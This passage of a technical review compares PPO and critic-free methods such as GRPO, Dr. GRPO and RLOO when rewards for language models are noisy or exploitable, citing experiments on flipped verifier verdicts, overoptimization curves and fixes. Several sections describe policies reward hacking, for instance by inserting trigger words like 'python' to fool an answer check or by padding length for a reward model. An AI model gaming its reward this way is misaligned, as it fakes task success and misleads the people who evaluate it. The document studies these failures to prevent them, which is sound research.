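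It can be hard to change the reward without also changing the algorithm. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* describes PPO and GRPO runs with two rewards, one for correctness and one that also accounts for how verifiable an answer is. For each algorithm, the two runs use the same starting model, data and optimizer settings. But the second reward gives some questions more weight than others, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would disturb those weights, so the second GRPO run omits the division. The two PPO runs therefore differ only in the reward, while the GRPO runs also differ in part of the algorithm.

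### Google's benchmark on summaries

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues at Google, 2025) is the largest experiment of this kind, comparing seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. On TL;DR, the Reddit summarization task, every algorithm started from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and had the same tuning budget. One set of runs used a learned 2-billion-parameter reward model, and the other used a rule that combined a length penalty with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference summary's wording reappears in the same order. The team also trained on the HH dialogues, but only with a learned reward.

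For the runs on learned rewards, two reward models of different sizes compared each policy's responses with those of the starting model. These are the percentages that the main policy-gradient methods won:

| Method | TL;DR, 2B judge | TL;DR, 7B judge | HH, 2B judge | HH, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54 | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| Actor-critic | 53 | 56 | 55 | 59 |
| REINFORCE | 60 | 64 | 62 | 67 |
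| REINFORCE with baseline | 66 | 69 | 64 | 69 |
| GRPO | 65 | 75 | 63 | 68 |

On TL;DR, GRPO ranked first of eighteen entries with the larger judge and third with the smaller one. PPO ranked tenth with both. Actor-critic, an older method that has a critic but not PPO's clipping, did about as badly as PPO, which suggests that the critic hurt PPO more than the clipping did.

Spangher and colleagues give no win rates for the runs trained on the computed reward. They report that the win rates roughly agree with an ordering by ROUGE, and they name GRPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, DPO, IPO (a relative of DPO) and imitation of the best of several samples as strong methods, but not PPO. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that a computed reward made PPO competitive, although such rough agreement does not rule out a shift of several places in the ranking.

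Even an exact match between the two rankings would be weak evidence about checks on mathematical answers, because both rewards in the experiment are imperfect measures of summary quality. A program can compute ROUGE, but the score measures overlap with a reference summary, not correctness. A misleading summary that reuses the reference's phrases can therefore score higher than a faithful one in different words. ROUGE scores are also graded and seldom tie, like those of a learned reward model.

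Each win rate was also measured on 200 prompts, which gives it a sampling error of about 3.5 points. GRPO's leads over PPO on TL;DR, 11 and 17 points, are probably not due to chance, but its leads of 6 and 9 points on HH are less certain. The team estimated the judge's accuracy at 70 per cent. If its mistakes were random, a policy that truly won 60 per cent of comparisons would score 54, one that won all of them would score 70, and the true gaps would be 2.5 times as large as the measured ones. But GRPO scored 75 with the larger judge, which is above that maximum. Sampling error could explain the excess. The judge may also share some preferences with the reward model used in training, in which case the measured gap exaggerates GRPO's lead.

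The search may not have been fair to PPO, even though each algorithm had the same tuning budget. Each was tuned over three learning rates, three KL weights and three values of one setting of its own, which was group size for GRPO and sampling temperature for PPO. The search did not cover λ or the critic's starting point, which made a large difference in other PPO experiments. PPO's best TL;DR runs under both rewards used a temperature of 2, the highest value in the grid, so its best settings may lie outside the grid.

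In the search, both methods did best with a weaker KL penalty under the rule-based reward than under the learned reward. PPO's best weight was 0.05 instead of 0.10, and GRPO's was 0.1 instead of 0.3. This fits the idea that the reward matters, since a reward that is harder to exploit would need a weaker penalty. However, the two rewards also have different scales, which could produce the same pattern.

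### A learned reward model and majority-vote labels

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, trained PPO and GRPO from identical starting points with two kinds of imperfect reward. In the dialogue experiment, a learned reward model scored an assistant's replies in conversations about matters such as deliveries, loans and housing. The policy and the reward model both came from Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o then talked to each policy and graded it against a fixed rubric for completing the task, covering the details of the request and replying fluently. The table shows the average of the three grades, in per cent:

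| Training step | PPO | GRPO | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.87 | 85.87 | 85.87 |
| 50 | 88.17 | 83.63 | 88.13 |
| 100 | 81.40 | 48.10 | 88.07 |
| 150 | 52.40 | 39.10 | 85.33 |
| 200 | 48.07 | 36.27 | 83.77 |
| End | 40.13 | 36.17 | 83.80 |

PPO and GRPO both collapsed, and their replies grew much longer as they did. Zhu and colleagues blame the reward model's preference for length. PPO improved for the first 50 steps and then declined, about 50 steps after GRPO did. The delay could mean that PPO resists a bad reward better, or only that its policy moved less at each step. By the end, their scores were 4 points apart, and both were less than half the starting model's score.

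VRPO, the team's own method, is PPO with a different critic. A narrow, noisy layer forces the critic to discard detail from the text, and extra training losses tie it to the predictions of a frozen language model. VRPO avoided the collapse that PPO suffered with an ordinary critic, although its score ended 2 points below the starting model's. At λ = 1, a critic only reduces noise, so the protection probably came from a λ below 1. In that case, a critic that largely ignores length can dilute the effect of a reward that favours length. The modified critic may also simply have slowed the policy's movement.

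In the reasoning experiments, a program compared answers with labels chosen by vote. The starting model answered each mathematics question five times, and the team kept the questions on which at least three answers agreed, using the shared answer as the label. Some labels were therefore wrong, and for a Llama model only 42 per cent were correct. In a variant, the models trained on the test questions, with labels from a vote over 32 answers.

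| Model | Questions used in training | PPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | separate | 20.60 | 14.41 | 23.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | separate | 34.55 | 35.19 | 36.59 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | separate | 32.51 | 32.43 | 32.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | separate | 22.79 | 23.88 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | test questions | 23.80 | 24.37 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | test questions | 23.97 | 24.89 | – |

(The Qwen rows average accuracy over four mathematics tests and three knowledge tests, the Llama rows over the mathematics tests alone.)

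In the first row, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 22.37 before training. PPO lowered that average by about 2 points and GRPO by 8, and GRPO's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 71.6 to 50.4 per cent. Dr. GRPO, which also has no critic, improved on the starting model and beat PPO by 3 points, so the lack of a critic can't explain GRPO's failure. In the other five rows, PPO and GRPO are within about a point of each other, and GRPO is ahead in four.

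GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a more likely cause. Suppose the vote produces a wrong label because the model usually makes the same mistake. If seven of eight responses match that label and the other is correct, GRPO gives the correct response an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for a rejected response in an evenly split group. Without the division, these advantages are −0.875 and −0.5. The division thus gives extra weight to lopsided groups, where a wrong label heavily penalizes a rare correct response.

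Three facts complicate this explanation. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's adjustment for response length, so the 9-point gap between the two methods on Qwen2.5-7B may not come from the division alone. REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group, averaged only 18.59 on the same model, below PPO. On Qwen3-1.7B, removing the division made no useful difference.

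No run in these experiments used correct labels, so the wrong labels may not have caused the rankings. Dr. GRPO might have beaten GRPO on clean data too. Starting from versions of Qwen3-8B, PPO and GRPO both collapsed under the learned dialogue reward, but neither collapsed under the partly wrong labels. The task changed along with the reward, but results differed far more between the two settings than between the two algorithms in either setting.

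### Reward source and critic start under PPO

*Tulu 3* (Allen Institute for AI, 2024) compared two rewards while keeping PPO, the starting model and the prompts fixed. The prompts came from GSM8K. One set of runs rewarded only correct answers, with 10 points each. The other set added the score of a general reward model, trained on preferences, to this reward. Each set covered six strengths of the KL penalty.

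The answer check alone gave higher GSM8K accuracy than the check combined with the reward model's scores. Adding the scores also made the results more erratic, especially the average over a wider set of tests. A plausible reason is that the scores still differ among correct responses, so training keeps changing the policy's style on questions it already solves. The experiment does not include a critic-free method. GRPO might suffer more from the combined reward, because dividing by the group's standard deviation would magnify the score differences in a group of correct answers.

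The answer check rewarded correct answers accurately but did not prevent overoptimization. With lower KL penalties, the policy moved further from its starting point, and its average score on the wider tests usually dropped. Training on an accurate reward for one task can therefore still weaken abilities that the reward does not cover.

In a further ablation, a critic initialized from the general reward model gave higher GSM8K accuracy and a higher overall average than one initialized from the same model as the policy. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite on contest mathematics, where solutions are much longer than on GSM8K. The results suggest that the best initialization for a critic depends on response length as well as the type of reward.

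### How random flips shrink the signal

Many studies imitate an unreliable reward by reversing some of a verifier's verdicts at random. The effect on the average update is easy to calculate. Let ρ₊ be the false positive rate, the chance that a wrong answer receives a reward of 1, and ρ₋ the false negative rate, the chance that a correct answer receives 0. The average observed rewards are

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid \text{correct}] = 1-\rho_-, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid \text{wrong}] = \rho_+$$

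With a perfect verifier, the gap between correct and wrong answers is 1. With random flips it is

$$J = 1-\rho_+-\rho_-$$

Subtracting a baseline removes the reward that correct and wrong answers have in common, so only the gap between their average rewards drives learning. Suppose the policy solves a question 25 per cent of the time, ρ₊ is 0.1 and ρ₋ is 0.2. Correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. The policy's mean reward is therefore 0.275, and the average advantage is 0.525 for a correct answer and −0.175 for a wrong one. Under a perfect verifier, the advantages would be 0.75 and −0.25. The noise shrinks both to 70 per cent of those values, matching J, which is 0.7.

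The same factor applies to PPO at λ = 1, RLOO and Dr. GRPO, and the update still points towards correct answers. Individual updates are about as noisy as before, so in this example the policy needs roughly twice as many responses to learn as reliably. If J is 0, as when a coin toss decides every reward, the policy learns nothing about correctness. If J is negative, the policy learns to give wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses J to summarize a verifier's two error rates. J measures how far the verifier's decisions are from random guessing.

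El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that GRPO's signal changes by a second factor, because flips also alter the standard deviation of the rewards:

$$\alpha = J\,\frac{\sigma}{\tilde\sigma}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards and σ̃ that of the observed ones. In the example above, the second factor hardly matters, and α is 0.68. But on a hard question that the policy solves 2 per cent of the time, σ is 0.14 and σ̃ is 0.32, so α is 0.31. Among 100 responses to that question, about 10 wrong ones and fewer than 2 correct ones would earn a reward. GRPO normally gives hard questions extra weight, and false positives remove much of it.

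Random flips can also lower the accuracy at which training settles, because they shrink the reward's part of the update but leave a separate KL penalty at full strength. With J at 0.7 and no division by the standard deviation, the average effect is the same as making the penalty 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as strong. Training for more steps would not by itself make up for that.

### Experiments with flipped rewards

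El Mansouri and colleagues tested these predictions by flipping the verdicts of an answer check on GSM8K. The table shows the percentage accuracy of two models trained with Dr. GRPO, measured against the true answers. The corrected runs used a method described below the table.

| False positives, false negatives | J | Qwen3-0.6B | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 | 74.33 | – | 65.69 | – |
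| 5%, 15% | 0.8 | 71.11 | 71.78 | 60.11 | 70.55 |
| 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 59.84 | 71.04 |
| 20%, 30% | 0.5 | 65.92 | 70.58 | 52.99 | 68.51 |
| 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 62.21 | 68.31 | 50.18 | 54.66 |
| 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 34.98 | 38.53 |

The correction subtracts ρ₊ from each observed reward and divides the result by J, which makes the average reward 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. It does not identify which verdicts are wrong. Since Dr. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean, the correction has the same effect as dividing every advantage by J. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, and a developer could get the same gradient by lowering the penalty and raising the learning rate.

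Accuracy falls steadily as J shrinks, but some models lose much more than others. In further runs on MATH, with 30 per cent false positives and 40 per cent false negatives, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points and Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2. With mild noise, the corrected Llama-3.2-1B runs beat the run with perfect rewards by about 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization, but the gain could also be ordinary variation between runs.

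The same study replaced the answer check with learned reward models, turning their scores into 0/1 verdicts. It estimated their error rates from correct answers and from answers that the team had deliberately corrupted. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, the uncorrected results allow a comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO under three rewards:

| Reward | False positives, false negatives | J | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
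| Answer check | 0, 0 | 1.00 | 78.38 | 74.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B reward model | 21.6%, 32.4% | 0.46 | 76.47 | 72.61 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 2.0%, 39.2% | 0.59 | 72.37 | 70.90 |

GRPO outperformed Dr. GRPO under all three rewards, so replacing the answer check with a learned reward did not reverse their ranking. The study did not train PPO. The reward models' scores were also converted to 0 or 1, which removed the small score differences that GRPO magnifies most when it divides by the standard deviation. The runs therefore don't show how the methods would have ranked with the original scores.

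The flip model fits these reward models poorly. AceMath has the higher J, yet it produced the less accurate policy with both algorithms, and again with Llama-3.2-1B. The Llama-based reward model, with a J of 0.46, harmed accuracy much less than random flips with a J of 0.5, which had reduced Dr. GRPO's accuracy to 65.92 per cent. One explanation is that the measured rates are misleading, because a policy's own mistakes differ from answers with altered numbers. Another is that a reward model repeats its errors across responses to the same question. For example, if it rejects every response, the baseline cancels the error, whereas independent flips create false differences between the responses.

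#### Why the damage varies between studies

Independent flips are especially disruptive when a question is too hard for the policy. If all eight responses are wrong, a perfect verifier gives them equal rewards and GRPO makes no update. If each reward has a 20 per cent chance of being flipped, at least one response receives a reward 83 per cent of the time. When exactly one does, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65, even though it is as wrong as the other seven.

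*Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that GRPO learned more slowly when 10 per cent of rewards were flipped and made no meaningful progress in 100 steps when 20 per cent were. The paper's method, S-GRPO, gives less weight to groups in which most responses receive the same reward. For an assumed flip rate p, it estimates the true success rate from the observed one and multiplies the group's advantages by a weight of at most 1 − 2p. The weight is zero if the observed success rate is so low or so high that flips alone could explain it. With 16 responses and p at 0.2, the method ignores any group with three or fewer rewarded responses, or with 13 or more.

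S-GRPO continued to learn at both noise levels. With an ordinary answer check and no added flips, its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.0 per cent on four mathematics tests, against 51.5 for GRPO and 53.5 for Dr. GRPO. However, S-GRPO also discards genuine but rare successes, which may be the most useful responses to a hard question.

Other experiments found much smaller losses. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* trained a 1-billion-parameter model with 10 per cent flips, for which J is 0.8. Two runs achieved 91 and 106 per cent of the accuracy gain from a perfect verifier. Final accuracy does not have to shrink in proportion to the signal, because a policy that learns more slowly can still approach the same level. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared several noise structures and model families, and its results are also consistent with such noise mainly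 slowing learning.

The kind of flip matters as well as the rate. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using three random seeds per setting. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 48.4 per cent with a clean verifier, 47.8 with 10 per cent false negatives and 46.8 with 10 per cent false positives. J is 0.9 in both noisy settings, so it can't explain the one-point difference between them. GRPO's second factor could explain some of that difference, since false positives do more harm than false negatives on hard questions.

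The clearest result for PPO is in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. A PPO run on Qwen2.5-7B raised MATH-500 accuracy from 4.82 to 72.02 per cent even though the rewards were reversed for 40 per cent of the questions. With clean rewards, accuracy reached 75.85 per cent. This result and the GRPO runs by Shen and colleagues don't show which algorithm tolerates random errors better. PPO looks far more robust, but the PPO experiment used a different model and reversed the rewards for whole questions instead of single responses. In the same survey, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30 per cent of the questions.

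### Noise added to a reward model's scores

Ahmadian and colleagues tested a different kind of noise by adding a normally distributed random number, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 3 or 5, to the reward model's score for each response. They compared RLOO with RAFT, which samples several responses and fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring one. Training reward, measured without the noise, fell for both methods, and it fell much further for RAFT at standard deviations of 3 and 5.

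RAFT is sensitive to reward noise because it relies entirely on how the responses are ranked. Suppose two responses have true scores of 2 and 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added to each. The worse response then gets the higher score about 41 per cent of the time, and RAFT trains on it. RLOO uses both responses, and the noise doesn't change its average update.

The test did not include PPO, so it can't show that RLOO is more robust than PPO. In theory, PPO could have done better, because a critic trained on many responses can average most of the added noise out of its baseline. With two responses per prompt, RLOO's baseline is a single noisy score, which doubles the variance that the noise contributes to each advantage. With four responses, the baseline adds a third as much noise variance as it does with two. GRPO would also shrink the useful part of its advantages, because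 it divides them by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has one of 3, that part shrinks to about 32 per cent of its size without noise.

### Random noise and exploitable errors

None of these noise tests measures what happens when a policy learns to exploit an error in the reward. For example, an answer check might accept any response that contains a certain phrase. If the phrase appears in 1 per cent of responses and the policy solves 25 per cent of the problems, the false positive rate starts at 1 per cent and J at 0.99. Random flips at that rate would hardly slow learning. But responses with the phrase always earn 1, while the others earn 0.25 on average, so training makes the phrase more common and raises the false positive rate.

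If the phrase spreads to every response, the rate reaches 100 per cent and J falls to 0. All rewards are then 1, so RLOO and GRPO make no further updates. PPO's advantages also fall to 0 once its critic learns to predict 1. Training then has no signal to correct the mistake. Random flips can't cause this, because no phrase or style makes a favourable flip more likely and the error rate stays where the experimenters set it.

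Gupta and Joshi show the difference in a controlled experiment on arithmetic problems. When the verifier accepted any response containing the trigger word "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a clean verifier. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because it offered too little advantage over solving the problem. The damage depended on how much reward the trigger earned and how often the policy produced it at the start of training, and J measures neither.

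Errors in AI judges can follow the same pattern without any deliberate trigger. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies on medical and science questions, with either a weak or a strong language model checking responses against a list of criteria. Before training, the weak judge agreed with a panel of reference judges 76 to 82 per cent of the time. During training, the reward from the weak judge rose sharply, while the reward from the panel rose much less and then levelled off. The stronger judge, which agreed with the panel 92 per cent of the time, reduced this gap but did not remove it.

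Learned reward models belong with these cases because their errors are repeatable, as the preference for length apparently was in the dialogue experiment. Averaging over more responses reduces random noise but does not remove such a preference. Corrections based on error rates have the same weakness because they assume that the rates measured beforehand still hold during training. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested these corrections against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

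## Whether critic-free methods exploit reward errors more than PPO

When a policy exploits errors in its reward, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Testing whether critic-free methods do this more than PPO requires tracking both rewards for both kinds of method, using the same proxy and starting model. The gold-reward curves for PPO and for critic-free methods come from separate experiments, so most of the evidence is indirect.

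### How PPO's gold reward rises and falls

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI established the design of these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, then trained policies against the proxies with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

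If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, this formula fits the gold reward:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α mainly determines how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β determines how soon it turns down. (The formula fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak:

$$d^{*} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^{*}) = \beta\, d^{*}$$

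With α at 0.6 and β at 0.2, for example, the gold reward peaks at about 1.5 at a KL divergence of 55 and returns to its starting value at about 400. Lowering β to 0.15 doubles the peak and moves it to a KL divergence of about 400. In the fitted curves, one value of α worked for every proxy size and only β varied, so a better proxy mostly delays the decline.

Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold reward keeps rising with the proxy, but more slowly. If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, each extra point of proxy reward comes with half a point of gold reward. The measured gold reward fell, so either the noise had some other distribution or the proxies also made systematic errors.

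The same study compared PPO with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n, the gold reward follows d(α − βd), with different constants. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 5.9 even when n is 1,000. PPO needed a far larger KL divergence than this both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. PPO therefore looks much more resistant to overoptimization when the gold reward is plotted against KL divergence.

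That impression mostly disappears when the horizontal axis shows the proxy reward. The two curves then look similar, although PPO starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and reaches a higher gold peak. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. This applies equally to PPO and GRPO, and a better test is to compare their gold rewards at the same proxy reward, then their peak gold rewards.

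The proxy reward can't replace the gold reward in such a test. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes runs in which a constraint held the proxy reward near a fixed threshold while the gold reward kept changing.

Gao and colleagues also varied PPO's KL penalty. A stronger penalty made the gold reward settle sooner, much like stopping early, but the gold reward at any given KL divergence stayed the same. They caution that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. If it also holds for GRPO, GRPO's different effective KL penalty, which depends on the spread of the rewards, changes how far the policy moves but not the gold reward it gets at a given KL divergence.

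*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) again used PPO and best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to DPO and its relatives, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. The formula for PPO fitted those win rates too, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. DPO has no critic and no separate reward model, so the curves' rise and fall does not depend on either.

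### A gold-reward curve for Dr. GRPO

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) plots proxy and gold reward against KL divergence for Dr. GRPO, a critic-free method. The team used it to train Pythia-1B to summarize Reddit posts, with a proxy reward model of the same size and a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters. The gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

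Under the gold model, the starting policy's summaries had a 15.7 per cent win rate against human-written ones. The win rate peaked at 55.8 per cent during training, then fell to 21.0 per cent by the end. Changing the number of responses per prompt made little difference, with final win rates of 26.2, 21.0 and 23.2 per cent for groups of 4, 8 and 16. Larger groups make the baseline less noisy but do not correct errors in the reward.

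The outcome varied much more with the model and the task. Dr. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-3B's win rate from 35.6 to 89.9 per cent on the same summaries, but lowered it from 47.9 to 42.3 per cent on general instructions.

Dr. GRPO therefore overoptimizes in much the same way as PPO. But none of these studies plots PPO's gold reward alongside that of RLOO, ReMax or GRPO. The peak near 100 can't be compared with the peaks in the OpenAI study either, because the starting models, prompts and reward models all differed.

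### Wrong advantage signs

Ono and colleagues trace much of this overoptimization to advantages with the wrong sign. If the proxy scores a bad response above the group's average when the gold reward would place it below, training makes that response more likely. In the Dr. GRPO runs, the share of responses whose advantages had the wrong sign grew during training. The proxy's accuracy at ranking pairs of the policy's own summaries also fell, approaching the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

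They illustrate the problem with an example in which a policy chooses among eight actions. Each action has six features, and the proxy and gold rewards are both weighted sums of them. Both rewards give the first three features a weight of 1.0. The proxy gives the other three a weight of 0.4, while the gold reward gives them −0.1.

Six of the actions use only the first three features, so three of them are good and three are bad under both rewards. The last two actions use only the other three features, with values large enough to earn the highest proxy scores. For example, if the features of one of these two actions add up to 5, its proxy reward is 2.0 and its gold reward is −0.5. Dr. GRPO converges on these two actions, and the gold reward falls sharply.

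This example uses the exact average update, so RLOO, or PPO at λ = 1 without clipping, would settle on the same two actions. It therefore can't show that Dr. GRPO is more vulnerable than PPO.

To reduce such errors, Ono and colleagues estimate how easily each advantage could change sign. Let h be the features that the reward model's last layer uses to score a response, and h̄ their average over the group. The smallest change to that layer's weights that would flip the sign of the advantage A has size

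$$\Delta = \frac{|A|}{\lVert h - \bar h \rVert}$$

A response has a small Δ if its score is close to the group's average or if its features are unusual. The method, SignCert-PO, multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is a threshold computed from each batch. With ε at 0.1, a response whose Δ is 0.4 keeps 75 per cent of its advantage, and one whose Δ is 0.05 has its advantage reversed.

SignCert-PO's final win rate on the Pythia-1B summaries was 60.0 per cent, compared with 21.0 per cent for Dr. GRPO. It still needed a KL penalty, because the gold reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very weak.

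PPO's advantages can be positive for some tokens of a response and negative for others, so the response has no single advantage sign to test. When λ is below 1, the critic's predictions also help determine the signs. Ono and colleagues gave an approximate formula for PPO's tokens but did not train a PPO policy.

Improving the reward model worked almost as well as changing the update. When the team periodically retrained the reward model to keep it accurate on the policy's new responses, Dr. GRPO's final win rate rose from 21.0 to 57.6 per cent, although the 57.6 figure comes from one run. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise found that the gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed as preferences were repeatedly collected and the reward model retrained.

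### What a fast rise in KL divergence shows

Two other studies say that GRPO exploits its reward model, based on how far its policy moved from the starting model. The first is the chat experiment in *REINFORCE++*. Hu, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 20,000 prompts, with a reward model fitted to about 700,000 human preferences. Under GRPO, both the reward and the KL divergence rose quickly, which they interpret as a sign of reward hacking. Their own method, REINFORCE++, reached strong rewards with a much smaller KL divergence. They then tested the policies on difficult chat requests from Arena Hard:

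| Method | Responses per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1, plus a greedy response | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

GRPO and REINFORCE++ tied on Arena Hard. If GRPO had damaged its policy by exploiting the reward model, its score should have been lower, unless Arena Hard rewards the same flaws or GRPO's score had been higher earlier in training. GRPO's responses were only 3 per cent longer than those of REINFORCE++, so extra length is unlikely to have raised its score enough to hide much damage. REINFORCE++ puts the KL penalty in the reward, while GRPO puts it in the loss, which could account for some of the difference in KL divergence. The experiment did not include PPO, so it compares critic-free methods only with each other.

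*Beyond Importance Sampling* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the second study, does include PPO. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts for 400 steps, with three random seeds per method. Their own method, RGPO, replaces PPO's clipping with a smooth weight on each sample. The table shows averages over the last 100 steps, with standard deviations across seeds.

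| Method | Penalty for moving away from the starting model | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.211 ± 0.046 | 0.434 ± 0.054 |
| GRPO | none | 0.236 ± 0.023 | 0.778 ± 0.153 |
| RGPO | 0.05 | 0.243 ± 0.056 | 0.364 ± 0.019 |

Sun and colleagues call the steady growth of GRPO's KL divergence a textbook signature of overoptimization. But only PPO and RGPO had a penalty that held the policy near the starting model, so the comparison can't separate the algorithm's effect from the penalty's. Without a penalty, PPO's KL divergence also keeps growing. In the OpenAI experiments, it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

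The rewards in the table also come from the reward model used in training, so they can't show whether the responses got better or worse. The 0.025 gap between GRPO and PPO is smaller than the variation between PPO's seeds.

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with a rival method more fairly by varying the strength of the KL penalty for both and plotting each run's final reward against its KL divergence. Most of the differences appeared to be noise. The rival method also learns values, so the result doesn't show the effect of removing the critic, but the same design would work for GRPO if the plot also included a gold reward.

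A large KL divergence from the starting model doesn't by itself show that a policy has become worse. If the starting model opens 1 per cent of its replies with "Sure" and the trained policy always does, this harmless change adds about 4.6 to the KL divergence. Useful changes can also make it large, because raising a policy's success rate on a problem from 2 to 100 per cent requires a KL divergence of at least 3.9 on that problem.

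A harmful change can also have little effect on the average KL divergence. For example, if the starting model gives a dangerous answer half of the time on one prompt in a hundred, and the trained policy always gives that answer on the same prompt, the average over all prompts rises by only 0.007.

### PPO and GRPO on the same learned reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared PPO and GRPO on the same preference data and judged the resulting policies separately from the training reward. In their first experiments, PPO overoptimized badly despite having a critic. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compare its responses with the starting model's. The reward kept rising while the win rate fell. After one pass through the data, the PPO model's length-corrected win rate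 on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 0.1 per cent, and its responses were more than twice as long as the starting model's.

The team's remedy is to limit the reward. If r is the reward model's score for a response and r_ref its score for a reference response, the policy receives

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

A response that scores 2 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores 6 points above gets 0.998, so extreme scores add little reward. With this change, PPO won 70.8 per cent of the comparisons. Capping the reward at a fixed value also reduced the hacking, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1.

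Fu and colleagues suspect that the critic is part of the problem. Very large rewards make the returns vary more, so the critic's predictions become less accurate and the advantages less stable. They tested the bounded reward with several algorithms on the HH dialogues. It helped PPO and an older actor-critic method more than GRPO, which they interpret as support for their explanation. If they are right, some of PPO's failures under learned rewards come from the critic's inaccurate predictions when rewards are very large.

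GRPO's division by the standard deviation could explain the same result. It already caps advantages at 2.65 in a group of eight, so bounding the reward should change GRPO less even if the critic is not the cause. Testing RLOO, which has neither a critic nor the division, could separate these explanations. If bounding the reward helped RLOO as much as it helped PPO, the critic would not be the main cause. A smaller benefit for GRPO could also mean either that GRPO exploited the reward model less to begin with or that bounding the reward did less to stop it.

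Other results don't give a consistent ranking. In the dialogue experiment by Zhu and colleagues, GRPO collapsed about 50 steps before PPO did. *Back to Basics*, by Ahmadian and colleagues, measured perplexity, which is low when a language model assigns a text high probability. Responses from RLOO and from REINFORCE with a baseline had much lower perplexity than PPO's, along with higher rewards and win rates, so the critic-free policies probably didn't earn their rewards with garbled text. They could still have exploited a reward model that overrated fluent padding, which is easy to predict. PPO performed unusually badly in that study.

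Some recent papers blame GRPO without testing PPO. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that dividing by the standard deviation, which GRPO does but RLOO doesn't, amplifies unreliable scores. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, argue more broadly that GRPO breaks down in long training runs with an ordinary learned reward because a single score can't represent several aspects of quality. Within a group, the response with the higher score always gets the higher advantage, even if it earned that score by improving one aspect at the expense of the others. But this is also true of RLOO, and of PPO at λ = 1 when two responses share a baseline.

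Umer and colleagues replaced the single score with a preference model that has three dimensions, each normalized separately. After three passes through the data, their policy won 56.5 per cent of its length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 41.9 per cent for GRPO with an ordinary reward model of the same size. Their method also monitors the balance between dimensions during training and strengthens the KL penalty when one begins to dominate. The gain shows that changing the reward and its safeguards can improve results substantially, but it does not show that GRPO exploits a given reward more than PPO does.

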